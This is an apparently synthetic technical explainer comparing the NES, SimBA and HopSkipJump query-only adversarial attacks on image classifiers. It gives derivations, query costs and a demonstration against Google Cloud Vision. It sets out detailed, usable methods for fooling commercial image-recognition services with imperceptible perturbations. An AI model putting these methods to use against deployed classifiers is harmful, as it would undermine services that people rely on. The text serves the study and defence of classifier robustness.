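# Query-only attacks on image classifiers: SimBA, HopSkipJump and natural evolution strategies compared

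## What is a query-only attack, and how is its success measured?

A query-only attack on an image classifier alters an image, usually by amounts too small for a person to notice, until the classifier labels it wrongly. The attacker can only submit an image, read the answer, change the image and submit it again, without access to a copy of the classifier or any of the pictures it was trained on. Each submission and its answer count as one query. Customers of commercial image-recognition services are in much the same position and pay by the query, so an attack that needs a thousand queries is a much more serious threat than one that needs a million.

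Three attacks from 2018 and 2019 cover the main ways of doing this. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) used an optimisation method called natural evolution strategies (NES) to work out, from the classifier's scores, which direction to change the image in. SimBA, proposed in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019), tries small random changes and keeps the ones that help. It fits in fewer than 20 lines of code. HopSkipJump, proposed in *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019), uses only the predicted label, not the scores.

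### Images, scores and labels

For a classifier, an image is a list of d numbers. Each number gives the brightness of one colour at one pixel, scaled between 0 and 1. A typical input for a model trained on ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 labels, has 224 rows, 224 columns and three colours, so d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528. The thumbnails of CIFAR-10, a smaller collection with ten labels, have d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072.

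The classifier is a function that turns this list into one score per label. The scores usually sum to 1, and the label with the highest score is the prediction. An adversarial example is an altered image x′, close to the original x, that the classifier labels wrongly. The difference δ = x′ − x is the perturbation. Chen and colleagues express the attacker's aim as a single number, which one can call the margin:

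M(x′) = (highest score of any wrong label) − (score of the correct label)

If the classifier gives a photograph of a husky 0.70 for "husky" and 0.20 for "wolf", the next-highest score, the margin is 0.20 − 0.70 = −0.50. An altered copy that scores 0.44 for "husky" and 0.46 for "wolf" has a margin of +0.02, so the attack has succeeded. Images with a margin of exactly zero form the decision boundary.

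This attack is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, and the margin becomes that label's score minus the highest score of any other label. Targeted attacks are strictly harder because only one label counts as success, rather than any of the 999 wrong labels in ImageNet.

### What the attacker can see

An attacker with full access to the model's structure and weights can compute the gradient of the margin. The gradient is a list of d slopes, one for each number in the image, each giving the rate at which the margin changes with that number. The attacker can follow these slopes uphill to reach the decision boundary quickly. Researchers call this the white-box setting, and any setting with less access black-box.

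An attacker with score access cannot see the gradient but can compute the margin of any submitted image, and so can detect a rise from −0.50 to −0.49. An attacker with only label access learns just the sign of the margin, so a rise from −0.50 to −0.01 looks the same as no change. SimBA and the main form of the NES attack are score-based, while HopSkipJump is decision-based, or "hard-label". *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) still uses this division and treats score-based attacks as generally stronger and harder to defend against.

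Real services often return something between a full set of scores and a single label. When Ilyas and colleagues wrote, Google Cloud Vision gave scores for a varying number of top labels, and those scores did not sum to 1; Google Photos attached labels with no scores. They therefore built versions of their attack for both situations and ran them, along with the version that uses every score, on the same kind of targeted task. With every score available, the median attack took 11,550 queries and the success rate was 99.2%. With only the top label and its score, the median was 49,624 queries and the success rate 93.6%. With only the top label, the median was about 2.7 million queries and the success rate 90%.

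What comes back from a query is one part of what an attacker may know. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks and sorted them by four properties:

- whether the attacker can query the target before making the final attempt;
- what a query returns: the label, the scores of the top k labels, or all the scores;
- how far the attacker's own data overlap with the data behind the target model (not at all, partly or completely);
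- whether the attacker has enough of those data to train a useful model.

A surrogate model is a model that the attacker owns and uses to guess how the target behaves. Suya and colleagues treat ready-made surrogates, which anyone can download, as a further subcategory.

All three attacks are in the row for attackers with no data of their own. HopSkipJump is listed under labels, SimBA under full scores, and NES under both full scores and top-k scores, where it is the only surveyed attack. SimBA's placement is a little strict, because Guo and colleagues also ran it against Google Cloud Vision, which returned only a partial list of scores. They took the original photograph's three highest-scoring concepts and lowered the largest of their scores until all three had dropped out of the top places.

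Suya and colleagues want researchers to compare attacks only when the attackers have the same knowledge. For example, a 2020 attack called ODS-RGF, which uses four surrogate models, had needed 1,242 queries on average, while the Square Attack, a score-based method that uses none, had needed 2,317. Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same four surrogates. It first tried adversarial examples built on the surrogates and used further queries only on the images where those failed, which reduced its average to 117. The published advantage of ODS-RGF had come from its extra knowledge, and the Square Attack was the better search method.

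### How far the image has moved

An attacker could always succeed by replacing the husky with a photograph of a wolf, so the perturbation has to stay small. Researchers measure its size in three ways:

- L0 distance = the number of positions i at which δᵢ ≠ 0
- L2 distance = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … ), summed over all d positions
- L∞ distance = the largest |δᵢ|

A perturbation that raises one value by 0.03, lowers another by 0.04 and leaves the rest unchanged has an L0 distance of 2, an L2 distance of √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05, and an L∞ distance of 0.04. Changing all 150,528 values of an ImageNet image by 0.04 each gives the same L∞ distance, but the L2 distance is 0.04 × √150,528, or about 15.5, which is about 300 times as large.

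All three distances are rough stand-ins for what a person would notice. Ilyas and colleagues limit the L∞ distance, Guo and colleagues mostly report L2, and HopSkipJump has a version for each, so a ranking of the attacks under one distance may not hold under another. The distances are easier to interpret on the 0-to-255 scale on which computers store brightness. An L∞ limit of 0.05 lets every value move by up to about 13 steps. An L2 distance must first be divided by √d, where d is the number of values in the image, so a distance of 2.30 on an ImageNet image is a typical change of about 1.5 steps per value.

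### Two problems that look like one

"Find a nearby image with the wrong label" can mean two different things once queries are scarce. In the fixed-distance problem the attacker accepts a limit ε on the distance and tries to get across the decision boundary inside it:

find x′ with M(x′) > 0, subject to distance(x′, x) ≤ ε and at most B queries

In the minimum-distance problem the attacker insists on a wrong label throughout and tries to bring the image as close to the original as the query budget B allows:

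minimise distance(x′, x), subject to M(x′) > 0 and at most B queries

The NES attack addresses the fixed-distance problem. Ilyas and colleagues set the L∞ limit at 0.05 and allowed the score-based version up to a million queries per image. HopSkipJump addresses the minimum-distance problem, and Chen and colleagues gave it a budget of 25,000 queries in their experiments.

Whether an attack solves the fixed-distance or the minimum-distance problem largely depends on what the attacker can see. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that covers 29 query-based attacks, assigns the fixed-distance problem to score-based attacks and the minimum-distance problem to decision-based ones, and notes that the two kinds start from opposite sides of the decision boundary. A score-based attack can start at the original image because the scores there already respond to small changes.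 An attacker who sees only labels learns nothing from such changes, since nearby images all get the same correct label. A decision-based attack therefore starts from a misclassified image, however different it looks, and works back towards the original. The restricted versions of the NES attack also do this, starting from an image of the target class.

SimBA fits neither description neatly. Guo and colleagues define a fixed-distance problem, with limits on the L2 distance and the number of queries, but their procedure never checks the distance and stops as soon as the label changes. The perturbation stays small because its L2 distance cannot exceed s√T after T steps of size s, so halving the step size allows four times as many steps under the same limit. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, they used a step size of 0.2 and a maximum of 10,000 steps, which limits the distance to 20. The average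 distance was 3.98.

### Success rate, queries and distance

Guo and colleagues judge an attack by its success rate, its query count and the size of its perturbations. They warn that accepting a lower success rate or larger perturbations can make the query count look better.

Suppose an attack needs 500 queries to fool the classifier on each of 80 images and 5,000 on each of another 20. With a budget of 10,000 queries per image, it succeeds on all 100, at an average of 1,400 queries. With a budget of 1,000, the same search fails on the 20 harder images, so the success rate falls to 80% and the average per success falls to 500. Guo and colleagues average over queries "until success" in this way, though they keep their own attacks close to a 100% success rate, which limits the distortion. *STROKE* (2026), which presents an attack that covers small parts of the image, counts every failure at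 the full query limit. In the example, that gives an average of 600 for the smaller budget, still far below 1,400, so the success rate has to be reported with either kind of average.

Means and medians also differ considerably, because a few difficult images can use up most of the queries. SimBA's untargeted attacks on ImageNet took a mean of 1,665 queries and a median of 944. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026), which uses SimBA as a baseline on CIFAR-10, reports a similar gap, with a mean of 233 and a median of 116 at a success rate of 99.81%. Ilyas and colleagues published medians, so their figure can't be fairly compared with SimBA's mean. An iteration is also not the same as a query, because one iteration may take several queries, as *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) notes in its formal statement of the problem.

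The tradeoff between distance and queries is most visible in HopSkipJump. On ImageNet, the median L2 distance of its untargeted version was 9.75 after 1,000 queries, 2.30 after 5,000 and 0.84 after 20,000. The targeted version was still at 38.79 after 5,000 queries. A query count for HopSkipJump is therefore incomplete without the distance reached and the attack's goal. Its success rate also means little without a distance, because an attack that starts from a misclassified image is successful from the beginning, as Guo and colleagues remark of two other label-only attacks. Chen and colleagues therefore count a success only when the perturbation is below a stated size.

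Because the experimenters held different things fixed, their headline results do not line up:

| Attack | Works from | Held fixed | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES attack (score-based form) | Scores | L∞ limit of 0.05; cap of 1,000,000 queries | Success rate; median queries |
| SimBA (untargeted) | Scores | Step size of 0.2; at most 10,000 steps | Success rate; average queries until success; average L2 distance |
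| HopSkipJump | Predicted label | Budget of 25,000 queries | Median distance at given query counts; success rate at given distances |

Guo and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, attack only images that the classifier already labels correctly, since a misclassified image would count as a success without any attack. Suya and colleagues would also measure the attacker's own computing time, but the number of queries remains the usual measure because queries can take money and time. Google charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries when Guo and colleagues tested its service, and they put the cost of some rival attacks at up to $150 per image. Google also limited traffic to 1,800 requests a minute, according to Chen and colleagues, so the maximum of 25,000 queries they allowed per image would take about 14 minutes.

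### What "gradient-free" means

None of the three attacks reads the model's gradient, which only full access provides, so all three are gradient-free in a loose sense. Ilyas and colleagues describe NES as a method for "derivative-free optimization", but they use it to estimate the gradient by comparing the model's scores for many noisy copies of the image. HopSkipJump estimates the gradient's direction by checking which noisy copies of an image near the boundary keep the wrong label.

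SimBA does not estimate a gradient. It tries a step in one direction at a time and keeps the step only if it lowers the score of the correct label. Suya and colleagues reserve "gradient-free" for such methods, and theirs is the more useful sense because it distinguishes methods by what their queries are for. This difference also affects where a method applies, since a search like SimBA's can run against a model that has no gradient to estimate, such as one whose scores change in jumps.

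Suya and colleagues find that, on neural networks, estimating the gradient tends to help when the aim is to reduce the distance from the original image, while gradient-free search tends to do better within a fixed limit on that distance, especially an L∞ limit. HopSkipJump fits this pattern, but the NES attack does not, because it estimates gradients to search within a fixed L∞ limit.

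## How does the natural evolution strategies attack estimate a gradient from scores?

The NES attack follows a gradient that the attacker must estimate from scores, because the classifier doesn't return it. The obvious method would need two queries for each value in the image. The attacker would submit the image once with the value raised slightly and once with it lowered by the same amount, then divide the difference in score by the difference between the two settings. Ilyas and colleagues attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier whose images have 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, or d = 268,203 values, so this method would need 536,406 queries for one gradient. At Google's price, those queries would cost about $800, and an attack needs a new gradient at every step.

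*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) still adjusted one value at a time, but used fewer queries by adjusting only some values at each step, choosing the ones likely to matter most. The NES attack instead changes every value at once, at random, and measures how the score changes.

### From noisy copies to a gradient

Let F(x) be the score that the attacker wants to raise. In a targeted attack this is the score of the target label. NES works with a smoothed version of it:

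J(x) = the average of F(x + σδ) over random δ

Here δ is a list of d independent draws from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and σ is a small number that sets the strength of the noise. J(x) is therefore the average score over a cloud of noisy copies of the image. The distribution of those copies, θ = x + σδ, is the search distribution, and π(θ|x) is its density. When σ is small, J and F have almost the same slopes, so the gradient of J will do. The derivation takes four steps:

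1. Write the average as an integral: J(x) = ∫ F(θ) π(θ|x) dθ. The image x appears only in π, because changing the image moves the cloud and leaves the classifier alone.
2. Differentiate with respect to x: ∇J(x) = ∫ F(θ) ∇π(θ|x) dθ.
3. The derivative of a logarithm is ∇log π = ∇π/π, so ∇π = π ∇log π. Substituting this turns the integral back into an average: ∇J(x) = the average of F(θ) ∇log π(θ|x).
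4. For the normal distribution, log π is a constant minus |θ − x|²/(2σ²). Its gradient with respect to x is (θ − x)/σ², which equals δ/σ.

The result is

∇J(x) = (1/σ) × the average of F(x + σδ) δ

The right-hand side contains only scores, which the classifier returns, and random numbers, which the attacker drew.

An average over a few dozen copies is very noisy, though. Suppose the target label scores 0.30 and σ is 0.001. Each copy then contributes about 0.30/0.001 = 300 times its own random direction, whatever the slopes are, and these contributions cancel only over a great many copies. Ilyas and colleagues therefore use every direction twice, with opposite signs, a technique known as antithetic sampling. With k random directions u₁ to u_k, the estimate is

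g = (1/2kσ) × Σ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

The 0.30 now cancels within each pair. The remainder, divided by 2σ, is the slope of the score along uᵢ, so g is an average of the random directions, each weighted by how steeply the score rises along it. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) point out in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, an earlier version of the same paper, that this is the obvious method with random directions in place of single values.

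The paper's text and pseudocode give different numbers of queries per estimate. In the text, a population of 50 includes the mirrored copies, which makes 25 pairs and 50 queries. The pseudocode draws 50 directions and queries each one twice, which would make 100. The median attack took 11,550 queries, which is a multiple of 50 but not of 100, and this favours 50 queries per estimate.

The name "natural evolution strategies" is also used loosely. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2020) note in *AdvFlow* that "natural" properly refers to a gradient corrected by the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the search distribution responds to a change in its parameters. Papers on adversarial examples use the plain gradient but keep the name. For this attack, the correction would not change the gradient's direction. The search distribution has the same fixed width in every direction,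 so the correction only multiplies the gradient by σ².

### The update and its sign

Having estimated the gradient, the attacker moves the image and keeps it within the allowed distance ε of the original x₀:

x_new = clip(x + η · sign(g), x₀ − ε, x₀ + ε)

The sign function replaces every entry of g with +1 or −1, so each step moves every value by exactly η. The clip then projects the result back into the L∞ ball by returning any value more than ε from its original to the nearest permitted value. White-box attackers use the same procedure with the true gradient and call it projected gradient descent. Signs suit an L∞ limit because the limit restricts each value separately, so the best small step moves every value by the full amount in its favourable direction. With the paper's settings, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, a value reaches its limit after five steps in the same direction.

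The update above needs a plus sign because F is a score to be raised. Ilyas and colleagues print it with a minus sign, next to an algorithm that estimates the gradient of a label's probability. If that label is the target, the printed update would lower the probability that the attacker wants to raise. Their 2017 version confirms that the aim is to maximise the log probability of the target class. A minus sign is correct when g is the gradient of a loss that falls as the attack succeeds. Among later restatements, *Output Randomization* (2021) has a minus sign, while *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) has a plus sign and a loss for the attacker to raise.

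An image with only two values shows the whole step. Let both values be 0.50, and let the target label's score be

F = 0.10 + 0.4 (x₁ − 0.50) − 0.2 (x₂ − 0.50)

The true gradient is (0.4, −0.2), but the attacker doesn't know that. Taking σ = 0.1 to keep the numbers readable, the attacker draws u₁ = (1.0, 0.5) and u₂ = (−0.5, 1.5) and submits four images:

| Image submitted | Values | Score |
|---|---|---|
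| x + σu₁ | (0.60, 0.55) | 0.13 |
| x − σu₁ | (0.40, 0.45) | 0.07 |
| x + σu₂ | (0.45, 0.65) | 0.05 |
| x − σu₂ | (0.55, 0.35) | 0.15 |

The slope along u₁ is (0.13 − 0.07)/0.2 = 0.3, and the slope along u₂ is (0.05 − 0.15)/0.2 = −0.5. The estimate is

g = ½ [0.3 × (1.0, 0.5) − 0.5 × (−0.5, 1.5)] = (0.275, −0.300)

The estimate's entries are inaccurate, but both signs are right. With η = 0.01, the image moves to (0.51, 0.49) and the score rises from 0.100 to 0.106. If the attacker had stopped after the first pair, the estimate would have been (0.30, 0.15), with the wrong sign on the second value. The image would have moved to (0.51, 0.51), and the score would still have risen, to 0.102. With ε = 0.05, five steps with the correct signs bring the image to (0.55, 0.45), and the clip cancels any further move in that direction.

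### How close the estimate comes to the true gradient

On an Inception v3 image, the attacker has 25 pairs to estimate 268,203 slopes. Such an estimate is usually measured by its cosine with the true gradient, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) still analyses its estimates this way. Ilyas and colleagues do not report a cosine for theirs. The derivation and figures below are a separate calculation that treats the score as linear near the image.

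Scale the score so that the true gradient has length 1, and let aᵢ be the part of uᵢ that lies along it. The slope along uᵢ is then simply aᵢ, and the estimate becomes g = (1/k) Σ aᵢuᵢ. It has two parts:

- Along the gradient, its length is the average of the aᵢ². Each aᵢ is a standard normal draw, so this is about 1.
- At right angles to the gradient there are d − 1 other directions. In each of them g is an average of k random products, with a typical size of 1/√k. Together they have a length of about √((d − 1)/k).

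The cosine is the length of the first part divided by the length of the whole:

cosine ≈ 1/√(1 + (d − 1)/k) ≈ √(k/d) when k is much smaller than d

For k = 25 and d = 268,203 this gives 0.0097, which corresponds to an angle of 89.4 degrees. The estimate is the true gradient, at about the right length, plus noise about 100 times as long.

Published theory supports this figure. A theorem in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) implies a squared cosine of k/(d + k − 1) for random directions of equal length, which agrees with the formula above. *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (Cheng, Wu and Zhu, 2021) derives an average squared cosine of exactly k/d for random, mutually perpendicular directions.

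A good estimate, with a cosine of 0.5 to the true gradient, would take about 89,400 pairs, or 179,000 queries. Processing the same answers more cleverly would not help much. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, prove that the NES estimate is nearly equivalent to least squares, the best available method for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance. Dropping the pairing would help slightly if the score were perfectly linear: 50 queries, spent on the unaltered image and 49 noisy copies, would give a cosine of 0.0135. But real scores curve, and pairing cancels much of the error that the curvature causes.

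### Why such poor directions still add up

On a linear score, the useful part of g, which lies along the gradient, is an average of squares and so is never negative, while the noise differs at every step. If the attacker added up the estimates from T steps, the useful part would grow T times and the noise only about √T times. Over 231 steps of 25 pairs, the attacker tries 5,775 directions, and the formula gives the sum a cosine of 0.145 with the gradient, about 15 times that of a single estimate.

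The L∞ limit also leaves a lot of room for noise. A signed step moves all 268,203 values by 0.01, so its L2 length is 0.01 × √268,203, or about 5.2. Taking signs multiplies the cosine by about 0.8, giving 0.0077, so the step advances about 0.0077 × 5.2 = 0.04 along the gradient. In general, the advance is η√(2k/π). It doesn't depend on d, because a larger image lowers the cosine and lengthens the step in the same proportion. About 21 such steps would advance 0.84, which is HopSkipJump's median L2 distance after 20,000 queries. If all the slopes were equally steep, about 50.4% of the values would move the right way, which is about 2,000 more than would move the wrong way.

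These calculations make the attack look more effective than it is, for two reasons. They ignore clipping, which discards any movement beyond the limit, and they assume that the gradient stays constant. The second assumption is roughly true over short stretches. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues followed the NES attack on 1,000 ImageNet images and found that the true gradients at successive steps typically had a cosine of about 0.9. A direction that helps at one step therefore mostly still helps at the next, although the gradient can change direction considerably over dozens of steps. The text of the 2018 paper also mentions momentum, which carries part of each estimate over to the next step and so averages out some of the noise, but the paper's update formula omits it.

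An attack can also succeed without an accurate gradient estimate. In another experiment from *Prior Convictions*, the attacker took a single signed step of 0.05, with a random 20% of the signs set correctly and the rest chosen by coin flip. The classifier then mislabeled more than 60% of 1,000 images. A single NES estimate is much less accurate than that, so this result doesn't explain the attack by itself, but it shows that the accumulated direction can be mostly noise and still fool the classifier.

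Using more than 50 queries per step would give a better direction but would not necessarily reduce the total number of queries. Cheng and colleagues studied this tradeoff for smooth, convex (bowl-shaped) functions, with steps proportional to the estimate. The progress they can guarantee per step is proportional to the squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient, so doubling the number of directions halves the number of steps and leaves the total number of queries unchanged. This result is only a guide for the NES attack, because a classifier's score is not convex and the attack takes signed steps, but it gives no reason to prefer a few good estimates to many rough ones.

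### The 2018 experiment

Ilyas and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images, each with a randomly chosen target label. The classifier was a pretrained Inception v3 that labelled 78% of images correctly. They used the same settings for every image: ε = 0.05, σ = 0.001, η = 0.01 and a population of 50. The median attack reached its target label with about 2% of the queries that the obvious method needs to estimate one gradient.

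Some images took far more queries than the median. The 2017 version reports a mean of 24,780 queries instead of a median, at the same 99.2% success rate. In that version, Ilyas and colleagues also ran the attack on CIFAR-10, where it succeeded on 99.6% of images with a mean of 4,910 queries. The obvious method would need 6,144 queries to estimate one gradient on CIFAR-10's small images, so the saving is much smaller when d is small.

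The high success rate also depends on the limit of a million queries. With a limit of 10,000, more than half of the targeted attacks on ImageNet would have failed, because the median query count was higher than that. Even the easier untargeted attack often runs out of queries under such a limit. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues report a success rate of 77.8% for it, with a mean of 1,735 queries per success. An independent run in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) had a success rate of 80.3%, with a mean of 1,660 queries and a median of 900.

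Ilyas and colleagues say their method is two to three orders of magnitude more efficient than earlier gradient estimation such as ZOO. They acknowledge that they had no direct comparison to support this, because ZOO measures distance in L2 and runs on a fixed budget. According to *Prior Convictions*, attacking an ImageNet classifier with ZOO takes hundreds of thousands of queries, which would make the gap closer to one or two orders of magnitude. Even by that estimate, the method needs far fewer queries than ZOO, though the size of the reduction is uncertain.

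### When the classifier returns less than a full set of scores

The attack described so far needs the target label's score at the original image. A service that returns scores only for its top few labels will usually leave the target label out, so the attacker has no slope to measure. The partial-information version therefore starts from a photograph of the target class, which already has the right label and the wrong appearance, and works towards the original:

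1. Clip the photograph so that no value differs from the original by more than 0.5.
2. Estimate the gradient of the target label's score with NES, and take a step that raises the score.
3. If the step pushes the target label out of the visible list, try a shorter one. If even a very short step fails, widen the permitted distance a little and shrink it more slowly from then on.
4. Otherwise reduce the permitted distance by 0.001 and repeat, until it reaches 0.05 with the target label on top.

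Going from 0.5 to 0.05 in steps of 0.001 takes at least 450 rounds. At 50 queries per estimate, that is 22,500 queries even without setbacks, nearly half of this version's median of 49,624.

When a service returns only a label, the attacker has no score to use, so Ilyas and colleagues measure robustness to noise instead. They make 50 copies of the image, add noise of up to 0.001 to every value, and calculate the share of copies that receive the target label. In a post on the method, they explain that the more adversarial an image is, the more likely its noisy versions are to be adversarial too. An image well inside the target label's region keeps the label in nearly every copy, while one on the decision boundary keeps it in perhaps half. Because this share changes with small changes to the image, the attacker can use it in place of the score in the partial-information procedure. If the classifier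 returns a ranked list of labels, the attacker can use the target label's average rank instead, which gives more detail.

Each substitute score takes 50 queries, so a gradient estimate takes 50 × 50 = 2,500. The median of 2.7 million queries is 54 times that of the partial-information version, so the substitute score accounts for nearly all of the increase. When all 50 copies get the same label, the share is flat and the attacker can't use it to estimate a gradient. The 90% success rate comes from only 100 images, so it is uncertain by about six percentage points either way.

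| Version | A query returns | Starts from | Images | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based | All scores | The original image | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Partial-information | Top label and its score | An image of the target class | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Label-only | Top label | An image of the target class | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million |

### The demonstration on Google Cloud Vision

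Ilyas and colleagues also tried the partial-information version on Google Cloud Vision, without knowing its full list of labels. Their original image was a photograph of skiers, which the service labelled "skiing" and "ski". They chose "dog" as the target and started the attack from a photograph of a dog. The finished image looked like the skiers, but the service's top labels were "Dog" (91%) and "Dog Like Mammal" (87%), followed by "Snow" (84%). *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017), a post by LabSix, the group behind the paper, describes this as the first targeted attack, to the group's knowledge, on a commercial classifier that returns only part of its output.

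It is a single example, with no success rate or query count. The limit was ε = 0.1, twice the limit in the ImageNet experiment, so each pixel value could change by about 25 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The 2017 version adds one untargeted example at the same limit. Ilyas and colleagues started from a photograph of a rifle and lowered the highest score of any gun-related label until the service no longer returned the original label.

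## How does SimBA change a label without estimating a gradient?

SimBA tests a possible move with every query, whereas the NES attack uses 50 queries to work out each move. Guo and colleagues reason that if the decision boundary is close, the attacker doesn't need to choose the direction carefully. Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy*, call SimBA a very basic form of coordinate descent, which improves one variable at a time. SimBA is still commonly used to test new models. For example, *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* uses it alongside NES and the Square Attack.

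### The procedure

The attacker needs the original image x, its correct label y, a step size ε and a set Q of directions. Each direction is a list of d numbers, like the image itself. The directions are orthonormal, which means that each has length 1 and any two are at right angles. The procedure is:

1. Start with no perturbation (δ = 0) and query the original image.
2. If y no longer has the highest score, stop and return δ.
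3. Draw a direction q at random from those in Q that are still unused.
4. Query x + δ + εq. If the score of y has fallen, add εq to δ and return to line 2.
5. Otherwise query x + δ − εq. If the score of y has fallen, subtract εq from δ and return to line 2.
6. If neither query lowered the score, discard q and return to line 2.

Line 2 needs no query because the attacker already has the current image's scores, so each direction takes one or two queries. In a targeted attack, the attacker keeps the steps that raise the target label's score and stops when that label has the highest score.

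In this example run with invented scores, ε is 0.2 and the classifier initially gives a photograph 0.48 for "husky", the correct label, and 0.42 for "wolf".

| Direction | "Husky" after adding | "Husky" after subtracting | Decision | Scores now (husky, wolf) | Queries so far | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 0.48, 0.42 | 1 | 0 |
| q₁ | 0.47 | not tried | Add | 0.47, 0.42 | 2 | 0.20 |
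| q₂ | 0.49 | 0.46 | Subtract | 0.46, 0.43 | 4 | 0.28 |
| q₃ | 0.47 | 0.47 | Discard | 0.46, 0.43 | 6 | 0.28 |
| q₄ | 0.44 | not tried | Add | 0.44, 0.43 | 7 | 0.35 |
| q₅ | 0.45 | 0.43 | Subtract | 0.43, 0.45 | 9 | 0.40 |

After nine queries the label is "wolf". The attacker never learned how steeply the "husky" score changes in any direction, only whether adding or subtracting a step lowers it. The attacker also ignores the "wolf" score until the label changes, and so would discard a step that raised "husky" a little and "wolf" a lot, even if that step gave the image the wrong label.

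### Why the perturbation stays small

The L2 distance after T directions is at most ε√T. To prove this, let αₜ be the step taken along the direction qₜ, so that αₜ is ε, −ε or 0. The perturbation is the sum

δ = α₁q₁ + α₂q₂ + … + α_T q_T

Its squared length is the sum of αₛαₜ(qₛ · qₜ) over every pair s and t, where qₛ · qₜ is the dot product. Two different directions are at right angles, so their dot product is 0 and all the mixed terms vanish. Each direction has length 1, so what remains is

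‖δ‖² = α₁² + α₂² + … + α_T² = Kε² ≤ Tε²

where K is the number of steps that the attacker kept. The distance is therefore exactly ε√K, which is at most ε√T. In the example, K = 4 and the distance is 0.2 × √4 = 0.40, while the bound for five directions is 0.2 × √5 = 0.45.

The proof uses orthogonality to remove the mixed terms. If the directions were not orthogonal, the steps could all point nearly the same way, and the bound would rise to εT. For 10,000 steps of size 0.2, the bound would be 2,000 instead of 20. Drawing directions without replacement matters for the same reason, because two steps along the same direction are not orthogonal.

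When they introduce the method, Guo and colleagues write that the distance is guaranteed to equal ε√T after T updates. That is true only if the attacker never discards a direction, and they later prove the correct bound, which is that the distance is at most ε√T. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also gives it as an upper bound. The proof doesn't account for the requirement that brightness values stay between 0 and 1. A pixel value of 0.9 can rise by only 0.1, so some steps are shorter than ε.

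### Step size against number of steps

Although half the step size allows four times as many steps, the attacker doesn't need that many. Guo and colleagues found that the correct label's score falls almost in proportion to the step size, on average. If each unit of distance along a typical direction lowers the score by s, then lowering it by a total of D takes about D/(sε) kept steps, and the final distance is

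ε × √(D/(sε)) = √(Dε/s)

Halving the step size therefore doubles the number of steps and divides the distance by √2. An attack that needs 400 kept steps at ε = 0.2 ends at a distance of 4.0. At ε = 0.1 it would need about 800 steps and end at 2.8, and at ε = 0.4 it would need about 200 and end at 5.7.

An experiment by Lord and colleagues roughly agrees with this. They ran a version of SimBA that takes its directions from a surrogate model, with a cap on the L2 distance. Raising the step size from 0.2 to 2 reduced the median number of queries on ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, from 91.5 to 11, which is about an eighth, where the formula predicts a tenth. The number of queries therefore depends heavily on the step size. Guo and colleagues say that SimBA is not overly sensitive to the step size, which is fair as a statement about whether the score falls.

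### What the steps add up to

Although the attacker never estimates a gradient, the finished perturbation points slightly along it. The following calculation treats the score as linear and assumes that its slopes along the d pixel directions follow a bell curve around zero. If the gradient has length 1, the average size of a slope is about 0.8/√d. After T directions, each with the helpful sign, the perturbation has length ε√T and has moved 0.8εT/√d straight down the slope. Its cosine with the downhill direction is the second figure divided by the first:

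cosine ≈ 0.8 × √(T/d)

SimBA's median untargeted attack on ImageNet took 944 queries, or about 629 directions at 1.5 queries each. With d = 150,528, the cosine between its total perturbation and the gradient is 0.052, an angle of about 87 degrees. If an attacker spent the same 944 queries on NES estimates at a single image and added them up, the cosine would be 0.056. So recording only the sign of each slope loses very little, and SimBA has the advantage that the queries it uses to test directions also move the image.

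The formula also shows why the choice of directions matters. The slope along a typical pixel direction is only about 1/388 of the gradient's length. An attacker who knew in advance which directions were steep would need far fewer directions.

### Single pixels or cosine patterns

Guo and colleagues tried two sets of directions. In the pixel basis, each direction is one colour channel of one pixel, so a step of 0.2 changes a single value by 51 on the 0-to-255 scale. In the cosine basis, each direction is a wave pattern spread across one colour channel of the whole image. The version using this basis is called SimBA-DCT, after the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses.

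For an image with n rows and n columns, numbered from 0, the pattern with frequencies j₁ and j₂ has this value at row i₁ and column i₂:

N(j₁) N(j₂) × cos[π(i₁ + ½)j₁/n] × cos[π(i₂ + ½)j₂/n]

The factors N(0) = √(1/n) and N(j) = √(2/n) for every other j give each pattern length 1. The pattern is flat when both frequencies are 0, and higher frequencies give finer ripples. On a 224 × 224 image, a step of 0.2 along the flat pattern changes all 50,176 values of one colour by 0.0009, or about a quarter of a level on the 0-to-255 scale.

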